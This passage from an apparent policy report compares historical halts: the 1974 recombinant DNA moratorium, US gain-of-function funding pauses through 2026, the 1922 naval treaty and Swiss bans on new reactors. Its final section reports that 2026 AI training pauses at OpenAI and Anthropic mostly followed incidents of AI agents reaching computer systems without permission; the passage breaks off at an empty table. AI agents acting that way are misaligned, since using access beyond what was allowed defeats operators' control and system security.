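The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", and Grace reaches the same conclusion. Neither describes any inspection, and the letter had not proposed one. A secret experiment could have escaped notice until the scientist tried to publish it. But the field was small and its scientists talked to each other, and anyone who broke the moratorium would have gained little from a result they could not announce.

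Several things made compliance easier. The field was small, most of its leading researchers knew one another, and many depended on the same few laboratories for enzymes and plasmids. NIH paid for the great majority of the work and could withdraw its support. The US government later used this power more bluntly to limit virus research. The wait was also short, with a meeting already promised for early 1975, and no company was losing sales.

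An episode two years later suggests that time and money mattered a great deal. By early 1977, several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, apparently by mistake. His colleagues learned of the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria for some weeks before destroying them. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time reported that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

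The field was still small in 1977, and NIH still paid for much of it. But the rules now had no end date, and the winner of the race stood to gain a valuable product. A single breach at one university cannot prove that these changes caused it, but it makes it seem less likely that scientists complied in 1974 out of a fixed professional habit.

### The argument over self-regulation

Scientists and historians met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise the anniversary meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original had become a "mythical sort of event". In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) sees the original conference's legacy more in the idea that scientists should govern themselves than in any particular rule.

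Critics had attacked that idea from the beginning. The organisers chose who came and what they discussed. They considered but decided against inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to talk about eugenics and who should control research. In his opening remarks Baltimore ruled out discussing the genetic engineering of people or the use of the technique for weapons. Alex Capron, one of the lawyers, told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because that was a decision for society. Mertz had come to a similar view about genetic engineering and had left recombinant work.

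Baltimore wanted a narrow agenda because he thought ethics and politics would get in the way of discussing safety. He was probably right, since the participants came close to deadlock on safety alone. Weapons also had another forum in the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between governments that took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*. The ethical questions had no such forum and came up again in Cambridge and in Congress, where scientists had much less control over the discussion.

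Public involvement did less harm than Berg and his colleagues had feared. Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there. The area now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

Recent historians have focused mostly on money. According to Cobb's *Money and murder* (2025), company representatives attended the conference, and many participants already hoped to make insulin in bacteria. News of Stanford's patent application had also begun to spread, but when a co-author of Cohen's asked him about it at the meeting, Cohen refused to discuss it. He later defended the patent partly as a safety measure, because Stanford could require companies that licensed the method to follow the NIH guidelines. Reimers had been more candid in August 1974, when he told NIH that the main safeguard was scientists'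 own restraint.

There is good evidence that commercial interests were present, but less that they weakened the safety rules, which became stricter between Asilomar and June 1976 while Boyer was founding Genentech to exploit the technique. The rules did change what Genentech worked on. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, and Boyer did not want to work in one. He hired chemists in southern California to build an artificial version of the gene, which avoided the restrictions because it contained no unknown human DNA. Genentech's bacteria were making human insulin by September 1978, a few months before NIH began to relax the guidelines.

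## The US funding pause on gain-of-function research, 2014–2017

On 17 October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The halt lasted more than three years. The field's main funder imposed it, whereas the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA had been a request from scientists to other scientists.

### Research that makes a pathogen more dangerous

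Gain-of-function research changes an infectious agent or toxin so that it causes more disease, spreads more easily or infects new hosts. Scientists use it to try to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines and treatments before an outbreak, according to *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. If biologists know which mutations help a bird virus spread among mammals, for example, veterinarians can look for those mutations in poultry. The danger is that an altered virus could escape from the laboratory, or that someone could use the published results to make a weapon.

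The argument over this research began with H5N1 bird flu, which by 2011 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. That year, separate teams led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam announced that they had made versions that could spread between mammals. Grens's *Federal Ban Lifted on Studying Most Dangerous Pathogens* describes a virus that ferrets could catch through the air. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people.

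In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to a voluntary 60-day pause. They would not make more H5N1 viruses that spread better among mammals, or experiment with the ones they had already made. The pause therefore restricted use as well as development, though researchers could still study how well natural H5N1 viruses spread. The pause ended up lasting a year. According to Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, the researchers resumed the work in January 2013, and the US government published new rules for such studies the following month.

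The next halt followed accidents in federal laboratories. In 2014, an accident exposed staff to anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage facility. The government cited these incidents as its reason for reconsidering which research it funded. Neither involved a pathogen that scientists had made more dangerous, but laboratories that made basic mistakes with anthrax and smallpox could presumably make them with an enhanced flu virus too.

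### The rule of 17 October 2014

NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) set out the terms of the halt, which covered influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. SARS and MERS are coronaviruses that cause severe respiratory disease. SARS killed nearly 800 people after it emerged in China in 2002, and MERS has killed about 35 per cent of the people known to have had it.

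The pause covered a project if it could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses better able to cause disease in mammals or to spread among them by the respiratory route. The test therefore depended on what a well-informed person would expect before the experiment. A study meant only to learn how a virus enters cells could still be covered if it was likely to produce a more dangerous virus. If such a virus emerged unexpectedly, the scientist would not have broken the rule by starting the experiment.

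The government called this a pause on new funding, and NIH applied it to new grants and to continuation funding, the later instalments of multi-year grants. NIH handled existing grants case by case, and the government encouraged researchers who already had their money to stop voluntarily. A laboratory that had just received a year's instalment could in principle have carried on until the money ran out, and NIH announced no way of checking who had stopped.

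NIH continued to accept applications for the paused research and told reviewers not to mark them down. When an application seemed to fall under the pause, NIH officials could work with the scientist to redirect it towards permitted experiments.

### What carried on

The pause did not apply to describing or testing naturally occurring influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, unless the tests were likely to make a virus more dangerous. Health agencies could keep collecting samples from patients and animals, sequencing the viruses' genes and comparing new strains with old ones, and manufacturers could keep making flu vaccines. Scientists kept their existing virus collections, including strains that would have been ineligible for federal funding if proposed after October 2014.

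The pause did not cover researchers with private or foreign funding, so it could slow the work only where US agencies paid for it. Those agencies fund a large share of infectious disease research, but other countries also have capable laboratories. The US government had no treaty or agreement with those countries to stop the work.

Some US researchers switched to work that the pause still allowed. Kawaoka told CIDRAP, for its article *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*, that his team had spent the pause looking for changes that help bird flu adapt to mammalian cells, using a system without live virus. When funding became available again, he planned to propose testing those changes in viruses. This displacement was modest. His team did not make the more dangerous viruses during the pause, but by the end it had a better idea of which ones to make.

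In practice, some of the halted research was hard to separate from preparing for existing diseases such as MERS, which was still infecting people in the Middle East. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who wanted to test drugs and vaccines against it needed either mice with human genes or a virus adapted to mice. Adapting the virus makes it more harmful to a mammal, which the pause forbade, although a virus adapted to mice is not necessarily more dangerous to people.

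### Twenty-one projects and ten exceptions

When the pause ended in December 2017, NIH director Francis Collins said that it had stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. The other 11 had remained on hold.

Reports from the end of 2014 gave lower figures, of 18 projects and seven exceptions, most likely because NIH identified a few more projects and granted a few more exceptions after the first weeks. Counts can also differ because one laboratory may have several grants, and because NIH could let a project continue either by granting it an exception or by deciding that the pause had never covered it. The ten exceptions do not include projects that NIH decided were never covered, such as EcoHealth's. Counts of stopped projects also leave out experiments that scientists redirected or never proposed.

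Only the head of a funding agency could grant an exception, and only after deciding that the research was "urgently necessary to protect public health or national security". At NIH, that person was Collins. The rule did not require review by an outside panel, so the agency that had chosen to fund a project also decided whether it was urgent enough to continue.

Almost half of the stopped projects eventually received exceptions. The exceptions may have undermined the pause, or the original definition may have covered a good deal of useful work that added little risk. The MERS projects fit the second explanation better, because of the problem with mice. A halt defined by what an experiment might produce will probably need generous exemptions, since nobody can list the harmless cases beforehand.

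### The dispute over EcoHealth's coronavirus experiments

The most disputed decision of the pause concerned a five-year NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit in New York, to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would infect people. The project never needed an exception to the pause. Some of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

In a progress report in May 2016, EcoHealth disclosed that its Chinese partners had combined parts of different bat coronaviruses to make two hybrids related to SARS. They had done this in September 2015, 11 months into the pause. EcoHealth now proposed to test whether the hybrids could infect cells and mice carrying human genes, and to make further hybrids from MERS. The NIH officials who managed the grant asked whether the pause applied.

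Much of what is known about their decision comes from emails that U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained by suing NIH and described in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The group strongly criticizes the research, but it quotes the officials' messages at length.

EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, argued that the first hybrids were only "SARS-like" and that nobody had shown that WIV-1, the bat virus at their core, infects people. He cited a 2015 study in which a similar combination had made SARS less infectious. He wrote that the proposed MERS hybrids would be so distant from the known human strain that they were highly unlikely to cause disease. He promised to stop all experiments and tell NIH if any hybrid proved more harmful than expected.

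More than a dozen NIH scientists received a summary. One of them, Linda Lambert, replied that the SARS-like viruses were "technically not covered by the pause". She thought the MERS experiments had more potential for gain of function, but was satisfied with Daszak's promise to stop. Several colleagues agreed in a sentence or less. On 7 July NIH told EcoHealth that the work was outside the pause, on condition that if a hybrid grew ten times better than expected, EcoHealth would stop at once and report to NIH. Daszak wrote back that he was happy to hear "our Gain of Function spending pause has been lifted". His wording could suggest that the pause had applied to the work, though he may have meant only the wait for NIH's answer.

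One of the SARS-like hybrids later made mice with human genes much sicker than the original WIV-1 did, and at some points in the experiment it grew more than NIH's limit allowed. NIH told Congress in 2021 that this result was unexpected and that nobody had shown that the bat viruses infect people. Anthony Fauci, former head of the NIH institute that funded the work, testified that the experiments did not meet the pause's definition of gain-of-function research.

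Richard Ebright, a Rutgers University professor and longstanding critic of gain-of-function research, called the decision a clear violation of the pause and Lambert's reading a deliberate misrepresentation. Steven Massey, a bioinformatics professor at the University of Puerto Rico, thought the reviewers lacked the expertise to question Daszak's scientific claims. Daszak had left out evidence against those claims. A study published three months before his letter had concluded that viruses in the WIV-1 group could infect people directly. One of the hybrids also contained a gene from a virus that Daszak had described to *Nature* as a "clear and present danger".

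The rule depended on what people could reasonably expect in 2016, so the outcome in the mice cannot settle whether NIH misapplied it. NIH's reading is defensible for the SARS-like viruses, because the rule named SARS viruses but not their relatives in bats. It is harder to defend for the hybrids built from MERS, which the rule did name. For those, NIH had to rely on a prediction, largely from the applicant, that they would be no more dangerous. NIH's stopping condition suggests that officials thought a more dangerous virus was possible, but a possibility was not enough for the rule to apply.

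The critics have the stronger argument about procedure. The officials had good reason to ask someone independent, and at least one of them kept raising questions after the approval went out. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, suspended EcoHealth's funding, partly because, it said, the group had failed to stop work and report the mouse result immediately. EcoHealth disputed this. The department later barred the group and Daszak from federal funds for at least five years.

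Genetic analysis has shown that the viruses in these experiments were too different from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have given rise to it. The origin of SARS-CoV-2 remains unsettled.

### How the pause ended

The 2014 rule had no end date and was to last while the government weighed the risks and benefits, a task it gave to an existing panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board commissioned a risk-benefit assessment of about 1,000 pages and a paper on ethics, and the National Academies held two public meetings. In its final report in mid-2016, the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight.

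The White House published guidance based on this work on 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. HHS took another 11 months to turn it into a procedure. NIH lifted the pause on the day HHS finished, 19 December 2017.

The new framework applied to any pathogen dangerous enough to count as a potential pandemic pathogen. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines this as a pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. HHS experts had to review a project before NIH could fund it if scientists were likely to create, transfer or use a version whose harmfulness or ability to spread had been enhanced. The experts applied eight criteria, including that the benefits justified the risks, that the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident, and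 that no safer method would answer the question equally well.

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter control, called the framework a small step forward but saw a flaw in the last of those criteria. He argued that a scientist who asks whether a particular strain could easily evolve to spread among ferrets can be certain only by doing the dangerous experiment, so the project will always pass. Tom Inglesby, a health security expert at Johns Hopkins University, objected to an exemption for surveillance, because a new strain is equally dangerous whatever the reason for making it. He would have preferred the reviews to be working before the pause ended. Laboratory scientists were mostly relieved. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, said that colleagues' work had been in limbo and that researchers had spent a lot of time justifying it.

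In its first five years or so, the framework led to only three or four reviews. They included bird flu projects from Kawaoka's and Fouchier's groups, both of which HHS approved. The low number might mean that very few scientists proposed such dangerous work, or that NIH, which decided what to refer, referred too little. For example, NIH did not refer EcoHealth's later experiments because nobody had shown that the bat viruses involved could infect people. Without a record of the borderline projects that NIH did not refer, the number of reviews is poor evidence for either explanation.

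### The order of May 2025 and the policy of 2026

The COVID-19 pandemic revived the dispute. In May 2024 the White House issued rules that would put more studies through special review, partly because of concern about US-funded work in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The rules were due to replace the 2017 framework on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy.

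NIH's first definition of the research to be paused was very broad, covering any study that could cause disease by making a germ or toxin more harmful or easier to spread, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). Lipsitch cautiously supported the pause, while other scientists warned that it could stop low-risk, high-benefit studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

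The list of suspended projects partly supports that warning. *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site Huxiu, reports 40 suspended projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. The suspension also covered some work on antibodies.

The replacement policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy bans only federal funding, and the document itself states that stopping all such research in the country would require a new law.

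| Rule | Organisms covered | What brings a project under the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding pause, 2014 | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | A reasonable expectation of greater harm to mammals or easier respiratory spread among them | No new or continuation funding without an exception |
| HHS framework, 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | A reasonable expectation of creating, transferring or using an enhanced version | Extra review before funding |
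| NIH suspension, 2025 | Any infectious agent or toxin | Enhanced ability to cause disease or to spread | Termination or suspension |
| New policy, 2026 | Any harmful biological agent | Seeking, achieving or substantially risking one of seven outcomes, with possible serious harm to society | Ban on federal funding |

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, including making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment or vaccines, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct one. If a project might lead to one of them, a single independent body must review it to make sure it does not fall under the ban. The ban does not cover developing essential medical products, or purely computational research unless that research involves a foreign country or institution the government considers a concern. Scientists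 can therefore still use federal money to design a new agent on a computer, but not to make it if the agent meets the ban's definition.

Several of these rules would have changed the EcoHealth case. The government now bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern. The ban also covers any project that produces a forbidden outcome, even unexpectedly, and the scientist must then stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that fails to do so can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Applicants still make the first judgement about whether their project raises concern, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project raises none.

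Researchers can still get around the halt by using private money. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report privately funded gain-of-function work once a year. The government only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and warns that refusing could count against them if they apply for federal funding later.

Critics disagree about whether the policy will be too permissive or too restrictive. Lipsitch said its "error bars" ran from one to the other, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The ban depends on whether an experiment could seriously harm society, and officials must also weigh that harm against possible medical benefits, so two agencies could reasonably decide the same case differently. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thought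 the policy was meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, and one of its officers argued for spending money on safer facilities instead.

How the policy works in practice depends on guidance from each agency. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that the projects suspended in 2025 would stay paused until NIH had issued its guidance and the review body had been set up. One part of the policy gives agencies 120 days to publish guidance, a period that ended on 17 November 2026, but another gives them 180 days, until mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes that included NIH notices up to 16 November, listed no such guidance and still described the projects as paused, a year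 and a half after the order.

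## Halts on building new battleships and new power reactors

Battleships and nuclear power stations were in everyday use when governments stopped building new ones, whereas the pauses in biological research left little for anyone outside a laboratory to keep using. In 1922, five countries agreed to stop building battleships, which their navies still depended on. Switzerland has refused to license new nuclear power plants since 2018, although its existing ones generate about a third of its electricity.

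### The Washington treaty of 1922

The treaty called the largest gun-armed warships capital ships, a term that covered both battleships and the faster, less heavily armoured battlecruisers. In 1921 the United States, Japan and Britain were building or planning bigger capital ships than any navy had used before. In a chapter of Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian John Maurer counts 12 unfinished American ships that were roughly comparable to Britain's *Hood*, the largest warship in service at 41,200 tons. Japan wanted eight modern battleships and eight battlecruisers. Britain's government could hardly afford another naval race, but it had reluctantly decided to compete.

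In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the US, Britain and Japan stop building battleships at once. He offered to scrap 30 American ships, half of them still under construction, if Britain gave up 23 ships and Japan 25, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012). The three countries signed a treaty with France and Italy the following February.

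The treaty, reproduced in full in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), let the five navies keep 70 named capital ships and barred them from starting new ones until 12 November 1931. After that, a navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, as long as its capital ships stayed within 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns with a calibre above 16 inches.

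Agreement required several exemptions. Japan had almost finished the battleship *Mutsu* and refused to scrap it, so the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two new ones to restore the balance. France and Italy, whose fleets were older, could start replacements in 1927 and 1929. Any navy could immediately replace a ship it lost by accident.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it began and finished a replacement ship and how large the ship was. A country could hardly hide a battleship that took years to build, but outsiders could not easily tell how much a finished ship weighed. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers later exceeded their limit by a thousand tons or more.

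Admiral Sir David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, worried that a long halt would leave British shipyards unable to build large warships when it ended. His concern had merit, because by the late 1930s Britain had too few armour plate factories to meet its needs and ordered some plate from Czechoslovakia.

### Rebuilding the old battleships

Navies could repair their ships as usual, but the treaty allowed major rebuilding only for defence against aircraft and submarines. For this purpose, a navy could add up to 3,000 tons of deck armour or bulges to each ship. Bulges are extra outer layers of hull that make a torpedo explode further from the ship's interior. Most navies could not change a ship's side armour or the calibre, number or general type of mounting of its main guns, but France and Italy could fit thicker armour and larger guns.

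Within these rules, the United States altered the main guns on several older battleships so that they could point higher and fire much further. British officials complained that American modernisation broke the treaty. Goldstein and Maurer report that by the early 1930s many US naval officers thought their battle fleet was better than Britain's, which had been modernised less.

Other navies went further in the 1930s. Italy more than doubled the engine power of two battleships from the First World War, raising their top speed from about 21 knots to 27. Japan lengthened the *Kongō*, a battlecruiser completed in 1913, and gave it new engines that could drive it at 30 knots. Like the later American work on warhead fuzes, these projects made old weapons more capable without replacing them.

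### Displacement into cruisers and aircraft carriers

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the next largest type of warship. It only barred them from exceeding 10,000 tons or carrying guns wider than 8 inches. Few existing cruisers were that large, but admirals soon treated the limit as a design target. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Between the world wars 1919 1939* describes a "new naval race" in ships just below the limit.

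By November 1928, Britain had completed seven 10,000-ton cruisers and was building six more, while the United States was building eight, according to figures ministers gave to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1928). In July 1930, a minister said that Britain had laid down no cruisers with guns of 6.1 inches or less since 1918 (Hansard, 1930), so all its new cruisers were of the heavier type.

An earlier count is less useful as evidence that the halt on battleships shifted building to cruisers. According to Hansard (1925), the five powers had laid down 41 cruisers since November 1918, including 19 in Japan. But that period began more than three years before the treaty, and the United States had started all ten of its cruisers before the Washington conference. The total number of cruisers had also fallen sharply since 1914, with Britain's dropping from 112 to 51. The powers competed more on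 the size and firepower of their cruisers than on numbers.

Governments tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 but failed, because Britain wanted many of them to protect its trade and empire. They succeeded in London in 1930, after the stock market crash had made naval spending harder to justify. The London treaty, available as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the halt on building capital ships to the end of 1936 and required the three largest navies to give up a total of nine existing ones.

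| Country | Capital ships under the 1922 treaty, after agreed changes | Capital ships under the 1930 treaty | Aircraft carrier limit, 1922 | Limit on cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 15 | 135,000 tons | 18 |
| Britain | 20 | 15 | 135,000 tons | 15 |
| Japan | 10 | 9 | 81,000 tons | 12 |

Britain cancelled three heavy cruisers under the new limits. The United States had planned to build 23 but would now complete no more than 15 before 1936, the British navy minister explained in Papers Past's *First Lord Explains*.

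Navies then shifted their effort again, to large cruisers with smaller guns, which the London treaty limited only by total tonnage. Britain had planned several small cruisers, hoping other countries would do the same, but switched to bigger ones when the United States and Japan did not (Time's *The Commons*). Japan armed its four *Mogami*-class cruisers with 6.1-inch guns, then replaced them with 8-inch guns after the treaties expired.

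The treaty limited aircraft carriers from the start, but it left navies plenty of room to build more. In 1922 the United States had one small experimental carrier and was allowed 135,000 tons of carriers. Each navy could also convert two of its condemned capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States completed two battlecruisers as the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

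Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count towards the 1922 limit. Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to take advantage of this, but the London treaty later counted carriers of any size.

### Why Japan left

Japan's admirals had resented the Washington Naval Treaty since 1922 because it gave them only 60 per cent of the American strength in capital ships, and they wanted 70. Their planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack Japan would need to be at least one and a half times as strong as the defenders. A 70 per cent ratio would have limited the US fleet to 1.43 times Japan's strength, but at 60 per cent it could be 1.67 times as strong, enough to win by the planners' reckoning. Japan had accepted the lower figure partly because Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications at most of their bases in the western Pacific.

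The London treaty made the quarrel worse. It allowed Japan 72 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers in 1935, but this would fall to 60 per cent as the United States completed its last three cruisers. Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi forced the treaty through against the wishes of the naval staff. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. According to a history published by the U.S. Naval Institute, opponents of the treaties then drove supporters out of influential posts in the Japanese navy. Japan also invaded Manchuria and left the League of Nations, so its leaders had less to gain from good relations with Britain and the United States.

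Japan gave the required two years' notice on 29 December 1934. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* says that Japan's government wanted to end the ratios and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". In the talks that followed, Japan demanded a common upper limit for the three largest navies. Britain and the United States refused, and the Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936.

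The halt therefore ended on schedule, with plenty of warning. Britain began two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it could. In a new treaty, the United States, Britain and France kept a limit of 35,000 tons on each capital ship, but Japan was not bound by it. Later in 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and had 18-inch guns. It also restored the *Hiei* to full fighting condition, having partly disarmed the battlecruiser under the London treaty.

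### Whether the treaty slowed the arms race or moved it

Some scholars doubt that the treaty stopped much. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz, whose view Maurer disputes, thought that governments would have cut battleship spending without the treaty because voters would not pay. Costlow (2022) similarly argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the treaty followed political trends already under way. He notes that in 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to assume there would be no great war for ten years.

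Maurer answers that the agreement was far from inevitable. Britain was preparing to build, and President Warren Harding had privately told a journalist that the United States would race the other powers if they refused his offer. Harding might have been bluffing, and Congress might not have paid for every ship. But shipyards were already building many of them, so the treaty stopped construction as well as plans.

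The scholar Hedley Bull accepted that the treaties had an effect but emphasised that they had encouraged work on carriers and submarines. The American figures suggest that this shift to other types of ship made up for only part of the tonnage the navy lost. The 12 largest ships the United States was building in 1921 would have totalled about half a million tons. By 1935 it expected to have 150,000 tons of heavy cruisers, and the two carriers it made from unfinished battlecruisers added 66,000 tons. Maurer also considers the cruiser race much cheaper and less provocative than the battleship race it replaced.

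Tonnage is a poor guide to military power, however. Carriers could strike from far beyond the range of any gun, and in 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft sank or damaged all eight American battleships at Pearl Harbor. Navies were already developing carriers before the treaty, but it gave them large hulls to experiment with and fewer battleships to spend money on.

Historians also disagree about who gained. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a widely read history of the US Navy in the Second World War, thought the country would have been better prepared without any naval treaties. According to Pearlman's (2010) review, however, John Kuehn shows in *Agents of Innovation* that the freeze on battleships left the US Navy stronger by 1941. The U.S. Naval Institute's history likewise credits the limits with pushing American officers to rethink their carriers, submarines and plans for fighting without Pacific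 bases.

The treaty did halt construction of one expensive kind of ship, and it shifted part of the competition to other kinds. It saved a great deal of money in the 1920s but did much less to prevent navies from becoming more powerful.

### Switzerland's ban on new reactors

Switzerland has twice stopped licensing new nuclear power plants while its old ones kept running. In 1990 voters approved a ten-year moratorium on new plants and, on the same day, rejected a proposal to phase out the existing ones. The moratorium did not cover improvements to existing plants, and in 1998 the government let the operator of the Leibstadt plant raise its reactor's power by about 15 per cent, so nuclear capacity grew without a new reactor. The moratorium expired in 2000, and voters declined to renew it in 2003.

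Swiss power companies applied to build three new nuclear plants in 2008. The government suspended the applications after the Fukushima disaster in March 2011 and decided two months later to phase out nuclear power. In May 2017, 58 per cent of voters approved a new energy law, which took effect in January 2018. It forbids the government from granting a general licence, the first approval a new nuclear plant needs. Nobody was building a reactor at the time, so the ban stopped only possible future projects.

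The existing plants have no fixed closing date and may run for as long as the nuclear safety inspectorate considers them safe. Six months before the 2017 vote, the Swiss had rejected a proposal to close every reactor after 45 years, which would have shut three of the country's five in 2017. Voters were therefore willing to forgo new reactors when the existing ones could keep running.

### Keeping old reactors running

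Operators can replace most parts of a nuclear plant as they age, including pumps, control systems and steam generators. The main exception is the pressure vessel, the thick steel container around the nuclear fuel, which would be impractical to replace. Neutrons from the fuel slowly make the steel brittle, so operators keep samples of the same steel inside the vessel and periodically remove some to test how brittle they have become.

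Swiss plants undergo a full safety review every ten years, and after 40 years the operator must also show that its plant can keep running safely. In 2015 inspectors found irregularities in the pressure vessel of Beznau 1, which began operating in 1969. The owner, Axpo, kept the reactor shut for almost three years, until it had shown that the flaws were harmless and dated from the vessel's manufacture. The Gösgen plant was out of service for much of 2025 because some of its pipes might not have withstood a particular kind of failure.

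Swiss operators can maintain their reactors without new ones being built in Switzerland, because they can buy parts and expertise from foreign companies that serve many other plants. Cost is a more immediate limit. The utility BKW closed its Mühleberg reactor in December 2019 because it did not think further safety upgrades were worth the money. Axpo has spent more than 2.5 billion francs on improving Beznau's two reactors and plans to spend another 350 million to run them until 2032 and 2033. Beznau 1 will be 64 years old when it closes. If Gösgen and Leibstadt run for 60 years, they will close in 2039 and 2044.

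Growth in solar power has more than replaced the roughly three terawatt-hours of electricity that Mühleberg produced each year. Swiss solar output rose from less than two terawatt-hours in 2017 to about six in 2024. But solar panels produce most of their electricity in summer, while Switzerland needs more in winter, when its rivers also carry less water to its hydroelectric plants. The country usually makes up the difference with imports. In 2022, with many French reactors out of service and Russian gas in short supply, the government paid hydroelectric companies to hold back water for an emergency and rented backup turbines.

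### The effort to lift the ban

Those worries helped a campaign to allow new reactors. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, the centre-right Radical-Liberals and some business representatives backed the popular initiative "Stop the Blackout". The government opposed the initiative but offered a counter-proposal that would lift the ban through an ordinary law. Parliament approved the counter-proposal on 18 June 2026, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* (2026). The campaigners then withdrew their initiative on condition that the law survived, according to SRF's *«Blackout stoppen»: Initiative bedingt zurückgezogen*.

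The Greens, the Social Democrats, the Liberal Greens and some members of the Centre party oppose the change, arguing that new plants would cost billions and hold back renewable energy (Swissinfo's *Swiss initiative challenges return to nuclear power*, 2026). An alliance of parties submitted more than 131,800 signatures (Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants*, 2026) to force a referendum, which required 50,000.

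The ban therefore remained in force in early December 2026. Voters will decide on 28 February 2027 whether to lift it, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*. If they keep it, the original initiative will come back and they will probably have to vote again.

### Whether dependence on old systems helped or hurt

Relying on old ships did little to weaken the naval halt at first, because a battleship only had to match the other side's battleships, which were ageing too. Each government could save money without falling behind, as long as the others also held off building. By the end of 1936, more than half of the American, British and Japanese capital ships were over 20 years old. Britain started building on the first permitted day, which suggests that the halt would have been hard to extend again. But Japan left because it wanted a larger share of naval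 power, which newer ships in the same proportions would not have given it.

A country needs a certain amount of electricity, whatever other countries are doing. Switzerland's 2017 ban on new reactors was easier to accept because the existing ones kept running, so nobody had to give up any electricity. As those reactors approach retirement, the country's dependence on them has become the main argument for lifting the ban. This argument is weaker for the next decade than for the 2040s, since Switzerland could hardly license and build a new plant before Beznau closes in 2033.

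## The AI training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped parts of their AI training in 2026, while their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, stayed in use. Most of these halts followed incidents in which AI agents (models that act through software tools) reached computer systems they had no permission to use. Each halt covered only part of a company's work, and most lasted days or weeks, compared with years for the halts on battleships and Swiss reactors.

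Several of the pauses concerned the environments that developers use for reinforcement learning. An environment consists of a task for the model, the software it works in, and the rule that scores the result.

| Began in 2026 | Company | What stopped | How long | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
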